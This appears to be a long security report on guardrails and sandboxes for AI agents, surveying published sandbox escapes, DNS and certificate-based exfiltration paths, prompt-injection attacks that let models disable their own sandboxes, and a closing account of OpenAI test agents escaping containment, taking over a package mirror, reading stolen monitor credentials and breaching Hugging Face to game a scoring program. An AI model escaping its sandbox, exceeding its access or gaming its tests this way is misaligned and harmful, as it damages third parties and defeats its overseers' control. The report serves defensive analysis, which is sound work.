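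The word "outside" causes some confusion because it can mean outside the model or outside the process. Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as an untrusted component and say that their enforcement layer "sits outside it entirely". NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which spent six months assessing agents, recommends controls outside the model's control plane. A guardrail in the harness is outside the model, because the model's output cannot change how the guardrail works, but it is still inside the process. A company worried about poisoned packages needs to know which kind of separation a product provides.

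### Integrity checks, signatures and isolation within a language

A guardrail can try to detect tampering by inspecting itself. When Microsoft's toolkit starts, it computes hashes of its own governance modules to detect changes. This can catch an altered file, but monkey-patching changes the copy in memory and leaves the file as it was. Repeating the inspection while the program runs would leave fewer changes undetected. However, malicious code in the same process could alter the inspection function or the result it reports, because both are in memory that the code can write to. A second function that checked the first would have the same weakness.

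Stopping this regress requires a starting point that the attacker cannot change. Many computers contain a security chip, called a TPM, that can record hashes of the software as the machine starts. Microsoft's April document says that the toolkit's integrity check is not backed by such hardware. Even if it were, the record would show what the machine loaded, and a poisoned dependency is software that the developer meant to load. It would not show what the package did to the process afterwards.

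Self-inspection still has some value because attackers who poison a popular package write one piece of malware for thousands of victims, and may not have prepared for a particular product's integrity check. An alarm on one machine can lead to the discovery of the whole campaign, as a bug in the March malware did. Developers can reasonably use the check as a detector, as long as they don't take a lack of alarms as evidence that the process is intact.

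The toolkit also keeps a log in which each entry depends on a hash of earlier ones, so changes to old entries can be detected. This protects entries that were accurate when written, especially if copies are already on another machine. It cannot ensure that new entries are true, because code that controls the process can log an approved action that never took place or omit an action that did. Even without an attacker, according to Microsoft's limitations page, the log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but does not verify the outcome.

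Digital signatures restrict who can get code into the process. According to Microsoft's launch post, the toolkit verifies signed plugins, which can keep out a plugin from an unknown publisher. But in LiteLLM's second compromise, seven months after the March attack, the company's own release system signed the malicious version. Signing is worthwhile because it reduces the number of people who could compromise the guardrail, but anyone who relies on it trusts the release security of every approved publisher.

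A more serious reply is that code in one process need not share everything, because a language can in principle confine code by giving it no way to refer to anything it has not received. Web browsers have long run scripts from strangers on this basis. Python, however, lets code inspect and change most of the objects in a program. It once included a module called rexec for running untrusted code in a restricted mode, but its maintainers disabled it in 2003 because of security holes they could not readily fix. Many Python packages also contain compiled code, to which Python's rules do not apply.

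WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs, comes closer to isolating a guardrail from other code in its process. Each module normally has its own region of memory and can call only the functions that the host program gives it. A package confined this way could not rewrite a guardrail elsewhere in the process unless the WebAssembly runtime had a flaw. Shared memory remains a problem for packages loaded in the ordinary way, as nearly all of an agent's dependencies are today. Confining them would mean rebuilding each package for WebAssembly and deciding which functions it may call. A library such as LiteLLM would still need the model keys to work, so confinement would protect the guardrail better than it would protect the keys.

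The history of browsers also suggests some caution about relying on a programming language alone to contain code. In 2018 Google's Chrome began running different websites in separate processes by default, partly because researchers had found that flaws in processors could let a script read memory it should not be able to reach. Chrome's engineers kept the existing restrictions on scripts and added the process boundary that the operating system enforces.

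### What in-process checks do well

An in-process check has a major advantage over the kernel because it can detect what the agent is trying to do. In Microsoft's .NET example, the check receives the agent's identity, the name of the tool and its arguments, such as the text of a database query. It can allow some tools, deny others and limit web requests to 100 a minute. The kernel can detect only that a program opened a file or sent encrypted data.

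Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (2026) makes a related complaint that existing tools do not model an agent's working cycle or specify when in that cycle they should be consulted. Palumbo and colleagues show what a check can do with this knowledge by translating a simulated airline's customer service rules into a policy for FORGE. One rule blocks a booking with checked bags if the customer never asked for any, and another blocks a cancellation if the customer's reason does not qualify. A permitted booking and a forbidden one could look much the same in network traffic.

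When FORGE refuses an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else. With the checks in place, the average success rate across three leading models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on a similar set of retail tasks. The models had the rules in their instructions both with and without the checks, so the gain came from enforcing them.

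Instructions alone are a weak defence. NVIDIA's team found that attackers routinely subvert guardrails written into the prompt, as well as those that ask a second model to judge the first. The methods include gradual manipulation and misuse of ordinary work such as installing packages. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, a post from April 2026, describes a test that gave an agent 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones. With only safety instructions to restrain it, the agent broke the policy 26.67 per cent of the time. Microsoft says that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, which fits 12 of the 45.

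A May version of Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the project's introductory document, gives the rate with the toolkit's checks as 0.00 per cent. This is plausible, but it mainly shows that the rules covered the cases in the test, since a rule that always denies a tool will stop every prompt that tries to make the agent use it. Microsoft ran the test itself on a small set of prompts. The post does not report how many of the 15 valid requests the toolkit let through, and a check that refused everything would also score zero. Every attack in the set was a prompt, so the test did not measure whether the toolkit can stop hostile code.

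In one test of FORGE, a document contained hidden instructions to send top-secret files to an outsider. An agent with only a warning in its prompt complied in all five trials, and with FORGE none of the attempts succeeded. On AgentDojo, a larger public benchmark of prompt injection, FORGE reduced the success rate of attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. But the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. That is a large loss for a company that uses agents to save time, though with a stricter policy of the same general kind the agent completed only 33.2 per cent.

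FORGE does this by recording which earlier messages and files may have influenced each action. Microsoft's toolkit examined each action separately, according to its limitations page in May. If the rules allowed an agent to read a database and to post messages on Slack, the agent could read the customer list and post it publicly without breaking either rule. Microsoft said it was working on rules for sequences of actions.

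More expressive rules are also easier to get wrong. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to delete two objects, A and B, once each. The monitor searches the agent's permissions in order. The first covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses up that permission. The agent can then delete A a second time, which the developer meant to forbid, but it can no longer delete B. Agenra includes a tool that checks for such problems before a new policy takes effect. In a test of 51 policy changes, the tool approved all 21 that preserved the intended work and none of the 30 that did not.

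These checks are also fast. In Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark*, evaluating a policy takes a median of about 0.009 milliseconds, or 0.07 milliseconds with trust scoring and the hashed log included. The launch post's promise of less than 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of decisions applies to the policy engine. With all the components included, 99% of decisions finish within 0.42 milliseconds. Messages between agents on different machines typically take 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly because of cryptography and the network.

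Speed, however, is a weak reason for keeping the only check inside the process. According to Microsoft's benchmark, a single call to a language model takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds, and its limitations page estimates that a network round trip takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. Even with the slowest round trip and the fastest model call, sending each decision to another machine would add about 5 per cent to the time of the call.

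## How do sandboxes confine an agent, and how have they failed?

A sandbox enforces limits from outside the agent's program, usually in the operating system or around a virtual machine. Code in the sandbox can rewrite anything in its own memory, but the kernel will still block it from opening a forbidden file. How well this works depends largely on how much the sandboxed code shares with the host, the system outside the sandbox.

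### Rules on a single process

The lightest kind of sandbox restricts one process and any processes it starts. On Linux, a program can use Landlock before it does anything risky to permanently give up rights, such as the right to write outside a project folder. On macOS, Seatbelt applies a profile of allowed and forbidden operations. The kernel enforces the rules in both cases. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes a kernel-enforced sandbox in Claude Code and a separate tool, nono, that applies a list of permitted resources when it launches an agent.

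The sandboxed process still shares almost everything else with the host, including the kernel and the user's session, where the user's other programs run. A gap in the rules can therefore expose whatever the user's account can reach, and a flaw in the kernel can expose the whole machine. Gaps are more likely if the profile allows everything by default, because its author then has to anticipate each dangerous operation.

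### Containers

The kernel separates a container's files, processes and network from the rest of the machine, filters the container's system calls and withholds some privileges from it. But the host and all its containers share the same kernel.

*Dirty Frag*, a post by a company that runs untrusted code, explains the danger using a Linux flaw of the same name. The kernel keeps copies of files in memory, in a page cache that the whole machine shares. The flaw let an attacker alter those copies and gain root (administrator) rights. An attacker who can exploit such a flaw doesn't need to defeat the container's restrictions one by one, because they can attack the kernel that enforces them.

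A similar flaw, Copy Fail, raised the same concern. E2B, which sells sandboxes for agents, suggests that customers of container-based services ask whether one customer could have written into another's page cache before the supplier patched its machines. E2B has an interest in making this argument because it sells a competing design, but McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, also cites Copy Fail as a reminder of the limits of a shared kernel.

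### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, on hardware simulated by software called a hypervisor. A microVM is a small virtual machine that isolates one workload, and Vercel, a cloud hosting company, calls it the standard way to run untrusted code for agents. An attacker who compromises the guest kernel controls only the guest, and needs another flaw or a careless connection to reach the host. The company behind *Dirty Frag* tested the exploit against its own sandbox on a kernel it had deliberately left unpatched, and the sandbox contained it.

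The guest and host still share the physical processor and memory, the hypervisor, and the parts of the host kernel that carry the guest's network traffic. They also share any folders connected to the guest. A flaw in the hypervisor or the host kernel can expose the host and every other virtual machine on it.

Suppliers add a network filter, often with a list of approved destinations, because none of these designs by itself determines which outside servers an agent should be able to contact. The filter can fail even when the rest of the sandbox works.

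### Flaws in the kernel or the virtual machine

On 23 July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed an escape from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could run in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that the agent exploited a kernel flaw to gain root access inside the virtual machine. It then reached the Mac's files through a writable connection to the Mac's file system.

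TechRadar quotes Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI as saying that the researchers only had to connect a folder and send one short message. The agent read and wrote files far outside that folder without a permission prompt. It could reach anything the user's account could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people running Cowork locally had been exposed.

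SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* describes a flaw that Linux developers had fixed in mid-June, more than a month before the disclosure, although "zero-day" normally means a flaw with no fix yet. Anthropic has since made cloud execution the default for Cowork, but SC Media UK reported on 27 July that people running it locally were still exposed. Accomplish AI advises them to restrict which folders the agent can access.

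The kernel flaw gave the agent control of only the guest. The agent reached the host Mac because the guest had a connection to the Mac's whole file system, which only the guest's root user was supposed to use. The design therefore relied on the guest kernel to protect the host, which a virtual machine is meant to make unnecessary.

A flaw disclosed in October came closer to breaking the virtual machine boundary. In August, Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to researchers who could escape its sandbox, which runs each customer's code in a microVM built with software called Firecracker. Lagonsin (2026), in *Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape*, reports that the programme also covered the network firewall, which runs on the host. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found that specially made network packets from inside a microVM could make the host leak its memory,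 crash or run the attacker's code. The flaw, nicknamed PwnEscape, was in the host's Linux kernel, not in Firecracker.

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo leaked host memory from Vercel's live service. Each packet could carry out about 32 bytes, the length of a common type of encryption key, and the guest could keep sending packets. Yibelo crashed a host and took control of it only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said that no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes another demonstration based on the same flaw.

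The Linux kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. To exploit it, an attacker must already be running code inside a guest. Operators of agent sandboxes should assume that an attacker can do this, because the sandboxes exist to run untrusted code. Linux developers have merged a fix, which The Hacker News describes as deliberately partial, and nobody had reported a real attack by mid-October. Vercel argues that the risk extends to shared infrastructure generally, because most large clouds rely on the same part of Linux.

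Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had told Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, to break out of the same sandbox. Vercel reports that the model examined the guest kernel and looked for ways to gain privileges, but did not escape. Yibelo's successful search used GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine, while people directed the work and checked the results. One model's failure to escape is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox is secure, particularly as models improve.

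### Holes in network filtering

When it announced the challenge, Vercel warned that agents do not need to cross a virtual machine boundary if the designers have overlooked one network path. GitLab (2026) describes, for example, how OpenAI's test agents reached the internet through a flaw in an approved package proxy.

The sandbox in which ChatGPT runs Python code had a path of this kind. It blocked ordinary internet connections but allowed lookups in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Resolvers pass a lookup on until it reaches a server responsible for the name, so the name can carry a small amount of data out and the reply can carry data back in.

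Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) demonstrated the problem with a custom version of ChatGPT set up as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms. The researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment, while ChatGPT told the user that it had not sent the data anywhere. No approval prompt appeared. Check Point attributes this to the model having operated as if the environment could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups that carried the data as a transfer.

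The researchers could also send commands into the container through the same channel. These commands bypassed the model and its safety checks, and their results never appeared in the conversation. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use. In September, Check Point Research described a different leak in ChatGPT's sandbox, a covert channel between users' accounts.

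Amazon responded differently to a similar report. Its Bedrock AgentCore service, which runs code for agents, has a "Sandbox mode" that permits DNS lookups. The security company BeyondTrust reported this as a sandbox bypass. Amazon replied that it allowed the lookups intentionally, because code in this mode needs them to reach its S3 storage service, and it changed the documentation instead of the service. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* advises customers not to assume that the mode blocks all outside traffic. Even if the mode worked as Amazon intended, customers who thought "sandbox" meant that no data could leave were at risk.

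Blocking or filtering DNS closes this path. Vercel offers a setting that denies all outbound traffic, including DNS lookups, and its firewall otherwise applies the list of approved domains to DNS. But on 12 October the security startup AIR reported another weakness of approved lists, which it found in Vercel Sandbox. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, attributes the problem to how servers handle digital certificates, the files that establish a server's or a user's identity. An agent could cause an approved server to contact an attacker's server and pass on data. The sandbox itself would never connect to the attacker, so its traffic would look normal.

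AIR's chief technology officer, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel had told AIR that it needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Hoffman's team found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule that out, and thought the flaw had existed for a long time. The filter had checked the first connection correctly but could not control what the approved server did next. A company faces the same uncertainty with every destination it adds to its list.

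### Host programs that act on the agent's files

An agent can also affect the host without breaking any part of the sandbox. Coding agents need to write files in a project folder, and other programs on the developer's machine read that folder. Some of these files specify commands that a code editor will run, or helper programs that Git, the standard version-control program, will start. If the editor runs outside the sandbox, it can run a command that the agent wrote but could not have run itself.

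*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways to cross the sandbox boundary in four coding products: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The security company Pillar, where all three authors work, began publishing the series on 20 July. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) gives the versions in which the vendors fixed the flaws and includes some of the vendors' replies.

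| Product | What the agent used | What acted outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook settings in the project | Cursor's hook engine | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Git settings | Cursor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project's Python environment | Cursor's Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Codex CLI | A Git command on the approved list | Git | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
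| Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Access to Docker, a program that runs containers | Docker's background service | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called it informational; the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation |
| Antigravity | An editor task in the project | The editor's task runner | Google downgraded it; Pillar lists no fix |
| Antigravity | macOS features the sandbox left open | The system's app launcher | Google downgraded it; Pillar lists no fix |

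In five of the seven cases, a program outside the sandbox acted on files or settings that the agent had changed. Such settings were safer when a developer wrote them and a colleague reviewed them. An agent that has read a hostile document can create or change them in seconds, and the developer may never look at them.

The Codex case also involved a list of commands the agent could run without approval. The list identified a command by its name, which suggested it only read data, but some of the command's options could write files. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a policy has to consider a command's arguments, the settings it will load and its side effects. That is much harder than keeping a list of names, because a program such as Git has many options and can start other programs.

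In the Docker case, a background service has more rights than the agent. If the agent can send requests to Docker, it can request a container with access to the user's home directory. Rules on the agent's own process don't prevent this, because Docker opens the files. Antigravity's macOS profile allowed any action it didn't explicitly block, and it let the agent start programs outside the sandbox.

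The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that three vendors issued patches while Google downgraded its two reports. But only three companies make the four products, and Miner's list shows fixes from just two of them, Cursor and OpenAI.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their priority because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. Developers use coding agents to work on repositories they did not write, so trusting one is common, although the need for trust does make an attack less certain. The model might also refuse the instructions, but Pillar's write-up on Codex, which Miner quotes, says that "Model refusal is not a security control."

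OpenAI's reply about Docker raises the question of what counts as an escape. A practical test is whether the sandbox's rules were meant to prevent the result. By that test, most of Pillar's cases are escapes, because a command ran on the host without approval. Access to Docker is less clear, because some developers grant it deliberately so that the agent can build and test containers. Cohen and colleagues apply a stricter standard, arguing that an agent that can write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place". That is too strict to be practical, since a coding agent must be able to change a project's files to be useful, and its sandbox still blocks direct access to everything else.

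Pillar has a commercial interest in the broader definition because it sells a product that tracks which host programs act on an agent's files, while the vendors have an interest in a narrower one. Still, Cursor and OpenAI changed their products in response to most of the reports, which suggests that they did not consider the behaviour acceptable either.

A flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in isolation, shows that a host program can also expose credentials. The product keeps a developer's keys outside the sandbox and adds them to the agent's requests as the requests leave. A developer can install a third-party kit for an agent and approve the services to which Docker may send keys. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that Docker did not check the destinations again on later runs. A malicious update to a kit could therefore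 redirect requests to the attacker's server, and Docker would send the real key there without prompting the developer again.

Payton Kennedy discovered the flaw, which affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, one earlier approval was enough. Docker released a fix in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. SC Media advises developers to upgrade, review their earlier approvals and replace their keys if they notice anything suspicious.

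### Sandboxes left off or misconfigured

Many agents run without a sandbox. McKerchar finds that most harnesses now include some form of sandboxing but leave it off by default. In Claude Code, for example, the user has to enable it. OpenClaw, another agent, has an option to run its tool calls in containers. According to its documentation, this is not a perfect boundary but limits the damage when the model does something foolish.

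Sometimes the agent can turn the sandbox off. OpenClaude, an open-source coding agent, gave its model a command-line tool with a setting that disabled the sandbox for individual commands. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, explains that the model could choose this setting in any tool call and that OpenClaude allowed this by default. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to run any command on the host. OpenClaude's developers had already classed the model as untrusted in their threat model. The entry, published on 2 June, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3. The developers fixed it in version 0.5.1.

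In September, The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reported a similar problem in DeepSeek's agent harness. Text from an attacker could lead an agent to disable its file access restrictions without the user's approval. The flaw is fixed in version 0.1.2-alpha.2 and later.

Neither attack required a flaw in the kernel or any hostile code in the agent process. The kernel enforces a sandbox's rules, but the harness controls whether they apply, and in these products the model could influence that. A user could check that the sandbox was on at the start of a session and still lose its protection a few minutes later.

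A settings file can create the same weakness. According to Vulners' entry on CVE-2026-25725, the sandbox failed to protect one of Claude Code's settings files if the file did not exist at startup. The folder around it was writable, so code in the sandbox could create the file and leave settings there for later. This mistake is easy to make when a sandbox protects particular files instead of the whole folder. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.2.

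### What an escape gains

An attacker who escapes a sandbox gains the privileges of whatever the escape reaches. The DNS channel in ChatGPT let data out and commands in, but those commands still ran inside the container. An attacker who exploited one of Pillar's cases could act with the rights of the developer's account. According to Cohen and colleagues, source code, SSH keys, cloud tokens and the right to publish packages are often close together on a developer's machine. In a cloud service, an attacker who controlled the host could reach every customer's sandbox on it.

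Safety checks may also run outside the sandbox. Suppose the software company in the earlier example puts the agent's shell in a sandbox and keeps the harness, the guardrail and the log outside, all under the developer's account. Hostile code in the sandbox cannot alter them, but if it escapes into that account, it can change the guardrail's files or the list of approved hosts, and delete log entries. In Vercel's design the firewall runs on the host, so an attacker with root rights there could disable it too. A monitor that watches the sandbox boundary also relies on that boundary to protect it from tampering.

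An attacker may not need to tamper with the logs to hide an attack. In the Docker Sandboxes flaw, the security logs did not show that Docker had added a key to the redirected request, so the activity looked legitimate. In AIR's demonstration, the only connection Vercel's filter could record was to an approved server. A company that investigated either case using these records alone could conclude that no attack had occurred.

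### What hostile code can do in an intact sandbox

A poisoned dependency does not have to escape if the sandbox already contains what the attacker wants. If the example company ran its whole harness in a container, with the repository token and cloud key inside, a package such as the compromised LiteLLM could read both. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* notes that every program in a sandbox can read a key stored there, and that an attacker who copies the key out can use it long after the sandbox has stopped.

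A network filter that ran outside the agent process and allowed only the company's usual services would have stopped the LiteLLM malware of March 2026 from sending stolen data to the attackers' address. But this works only if the harness runs inside the sandbox along with the shell.

Even then, the hostile code can use whatever the filter permits. McKerchar warns that a sandbox offers no protection against abuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job. The example agent's sandbox has to let the agent change the company's repository, so a poisoned package could use the same connection to add hostile code there.

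## What happened when OpenAI's agents left their test environment in 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker took part, and the agents were trying to do well on the test. OpenAI called their actions unintended in the technical report it published on 26 August. The incident shows how the barriers around an agent perform against a capable and persistent opponent.

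### The intended design

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran each attempt in its own container, with a virtual machine around it, and gave the agent tools such as a shell. Separate controls determined which network addresses the agent could reach. An agent that took over its container would therefore still face a barrier it did not control. OpenAI also meant to separate agents working on different tasks.

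Agents often need to install packages, but OpenAI did not want every container contacting public registries. It ran JFrog's Artifactory on its own machines as an internal package mirror, a server that fetches packages from those registries and keeps copies. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing packages through this mirror.

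Many workloads used the same credential to reach the mirror, which needed internet access to download packages. It could therefore become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, by using its internet access on the agents' behalf. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, describes giving every agent access to one networked component as a classic isolation failure. A mirror is still much safer than direct access to the registries, but this one was effectively part of the network boundary, and OpenAI treated it as a supporting service.

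OpenAI had also deliberately turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, because they would have interfered with a test meant to measure the models' full ability. The models also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in production. Containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox and the network controls.

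### The first takeover of the mirror

The agents had begun probing the mirror in May, during training. Some had tasks that required files they could not reach. On 8 May one tried to get the mirror to fetch outside material and failed, but by 26 May others had succeeded. An internal team noticed disallowed internet access around then. OpenAI says it did not yet understand what this meant for containment.

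On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the mirror. They created an account that would outlast the run, and within days they could execute commands on the mirror. They also used the mirror to share discoveries between runs that were supposed to be separate.

A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the mirror to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents kept their access for another week, until their heavy use of the mirror made it crash late on 4 July. When responders investigated the next day, they found the unauthorised account and other signs of a full takeover. They took the mirror offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

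OpenAI had a rebuilt mirror running early on 6 July. The company removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the parts of the mirror that contained the known flaw, restricted the requests agents could make and reported the flaw to JFrog. These were reasonable repairs to the weaknesses the agents had used, but the containers could still reach the mirror, and the mirror could still reach the internet.

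Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt mirror came online, agents again reached the internet through it by exploiting a different flaw.

### The two barriers on 9 July

On 9 July an agent working on an ExploitGym task gained root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox. Later that night a second agent independently did the same, then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. Root access to the virtual machine did not let the agent override these controls, because OpenAI enforced them separately.

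The network controls worked as a second barrier for a time, but they had to let the agent contact the mirror and the mirror contact the internet. The agent exploited the mirror to reach the internet through it, which OpenAI had meant to forbid, and did not have to disable the network controls or find a flaw in them.

The sandbox and the network controls were separate, but both relied on the mirror. The sandbox needed it for packages, and the network controls made an exception for it, so a flaw in the mirror could let an agent out even if its virtual machine was intact. Other agents had apparently got out this way the day before, since OpenAI's account places the first root access on 9 July. A stronger virtual machine alone would not have kept them off the internet.

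An attacker who controls a mirror can also poison the software that other machines fetch from it. Beginning on 9 July, agents used another previously unknown flaw to make the mirror store a container image (the packaged files a container starts from) under the name of a trusted one. They aimed to run code on the machine that an agent was supposed to break into, which would have completed its task. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the image. A workload that requested the image by its hash should have rejected the substitute.

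JFrog has since fixed the flaw that gave the agents internet access, according to Forlini (2026). The release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026). Companies that host their own copy of Artifactory should check that they have that version or later.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Once online, agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used exposed credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 production workers, the servers that process users' datasets, and to gain root access to at least one production machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to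 having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours.

Most of the work came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, also took part. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

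OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. But METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so they could get it to accept those answers as earned. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which did not improve their scores because OpenAI's own version of the scoring program did not check how an agent had found its answer.

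Some limits held during the attack. One agent obtained a worker's temporary credentials, which let it read details of that machine, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Agents also took over a program that a customer had left open on Modal, a cloud hosting service, and used it as a base. They had root access inside the customer's container, but Modal says its platform and isolation were not compromised. It is unclear whether the agents seriously tried to escape the container.

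Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. A human intruder might have given up, but agents can replace a failed approach quickly and with little effort. Failed actions also leave evidence for defenders. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

### From the alert to the disclosure

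On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were involved.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the mirror's access rights. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems. They also used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape from a container to its host machine, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. These actions were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI says they did not affect customer data.

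Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the stolen secrets included sensor credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them, but leaving them within the agents' reach was risky because an intruder with a monitor's credentials may be able to interfere with it. A monitor is safer if the systems it watches hold no credentials that can change how it works.

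In another run that day, agents using a different internal model found a key in the mirror's storage, where earlier agents had left it after stealing it on 13 July. The new agents used it to create an administrator credential. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have prevented this, because anyone with the key could create new credentials until OpenAI replaced it.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, and its records also contained the address of OpenAI's mirror. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the breach ended.

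### The missed warnings

OpenAI had three chances to intervene before the breach: when staff saw the internet access in May, when the alert came on 27 June, and when staff discovered the takeover on 5 July. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the summary it published the same day, it says they "should have", which is a clearer admission.

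Security specialists were harsher in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Jake Williams points out that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the mirror but did not add enough monitoring to detect another attempt, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit welcomes the publication of OpenAI's postmortem but thinks it reveals many missing controls, and she faults OpenAI for giving other defenders little practical advice.

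OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. One possible reason is that hacking tests are supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so their alerts are easy to dismiss. The target of the activity therefore matters more than how it looks. An agent told to attack a particular program has gone outside the test if it scans the company's network. Staff could have agreed beforehand to stop the run if an agent targeted anything outside its task.

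Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois thinks OpenAI relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as the agent gains new capabilities (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). On this view, OpenAI should have reconsidered whether to continue each time the agents gained new access. The discovery on 5 July was an obvious time to do so, and OpenAI resumed testing two days later.

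Hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were, and different teams saw different parts of the problem. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know how the agents were working together or why it mattered. But the models' abilities should not have been a complete surprise. Barry writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that expert assessments and benchmarks had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out this kind of attack.

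OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review does little to settle who should have acted. The public account of the decisions in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

The law may not require disclosure in such cases either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. OpenAI never released the model that carried out most of the breach.

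### Would the missing safeguards have helped?

OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have caught much of this behaviour. When it repeated the test with the instructions and harness from its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. Its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI examined.

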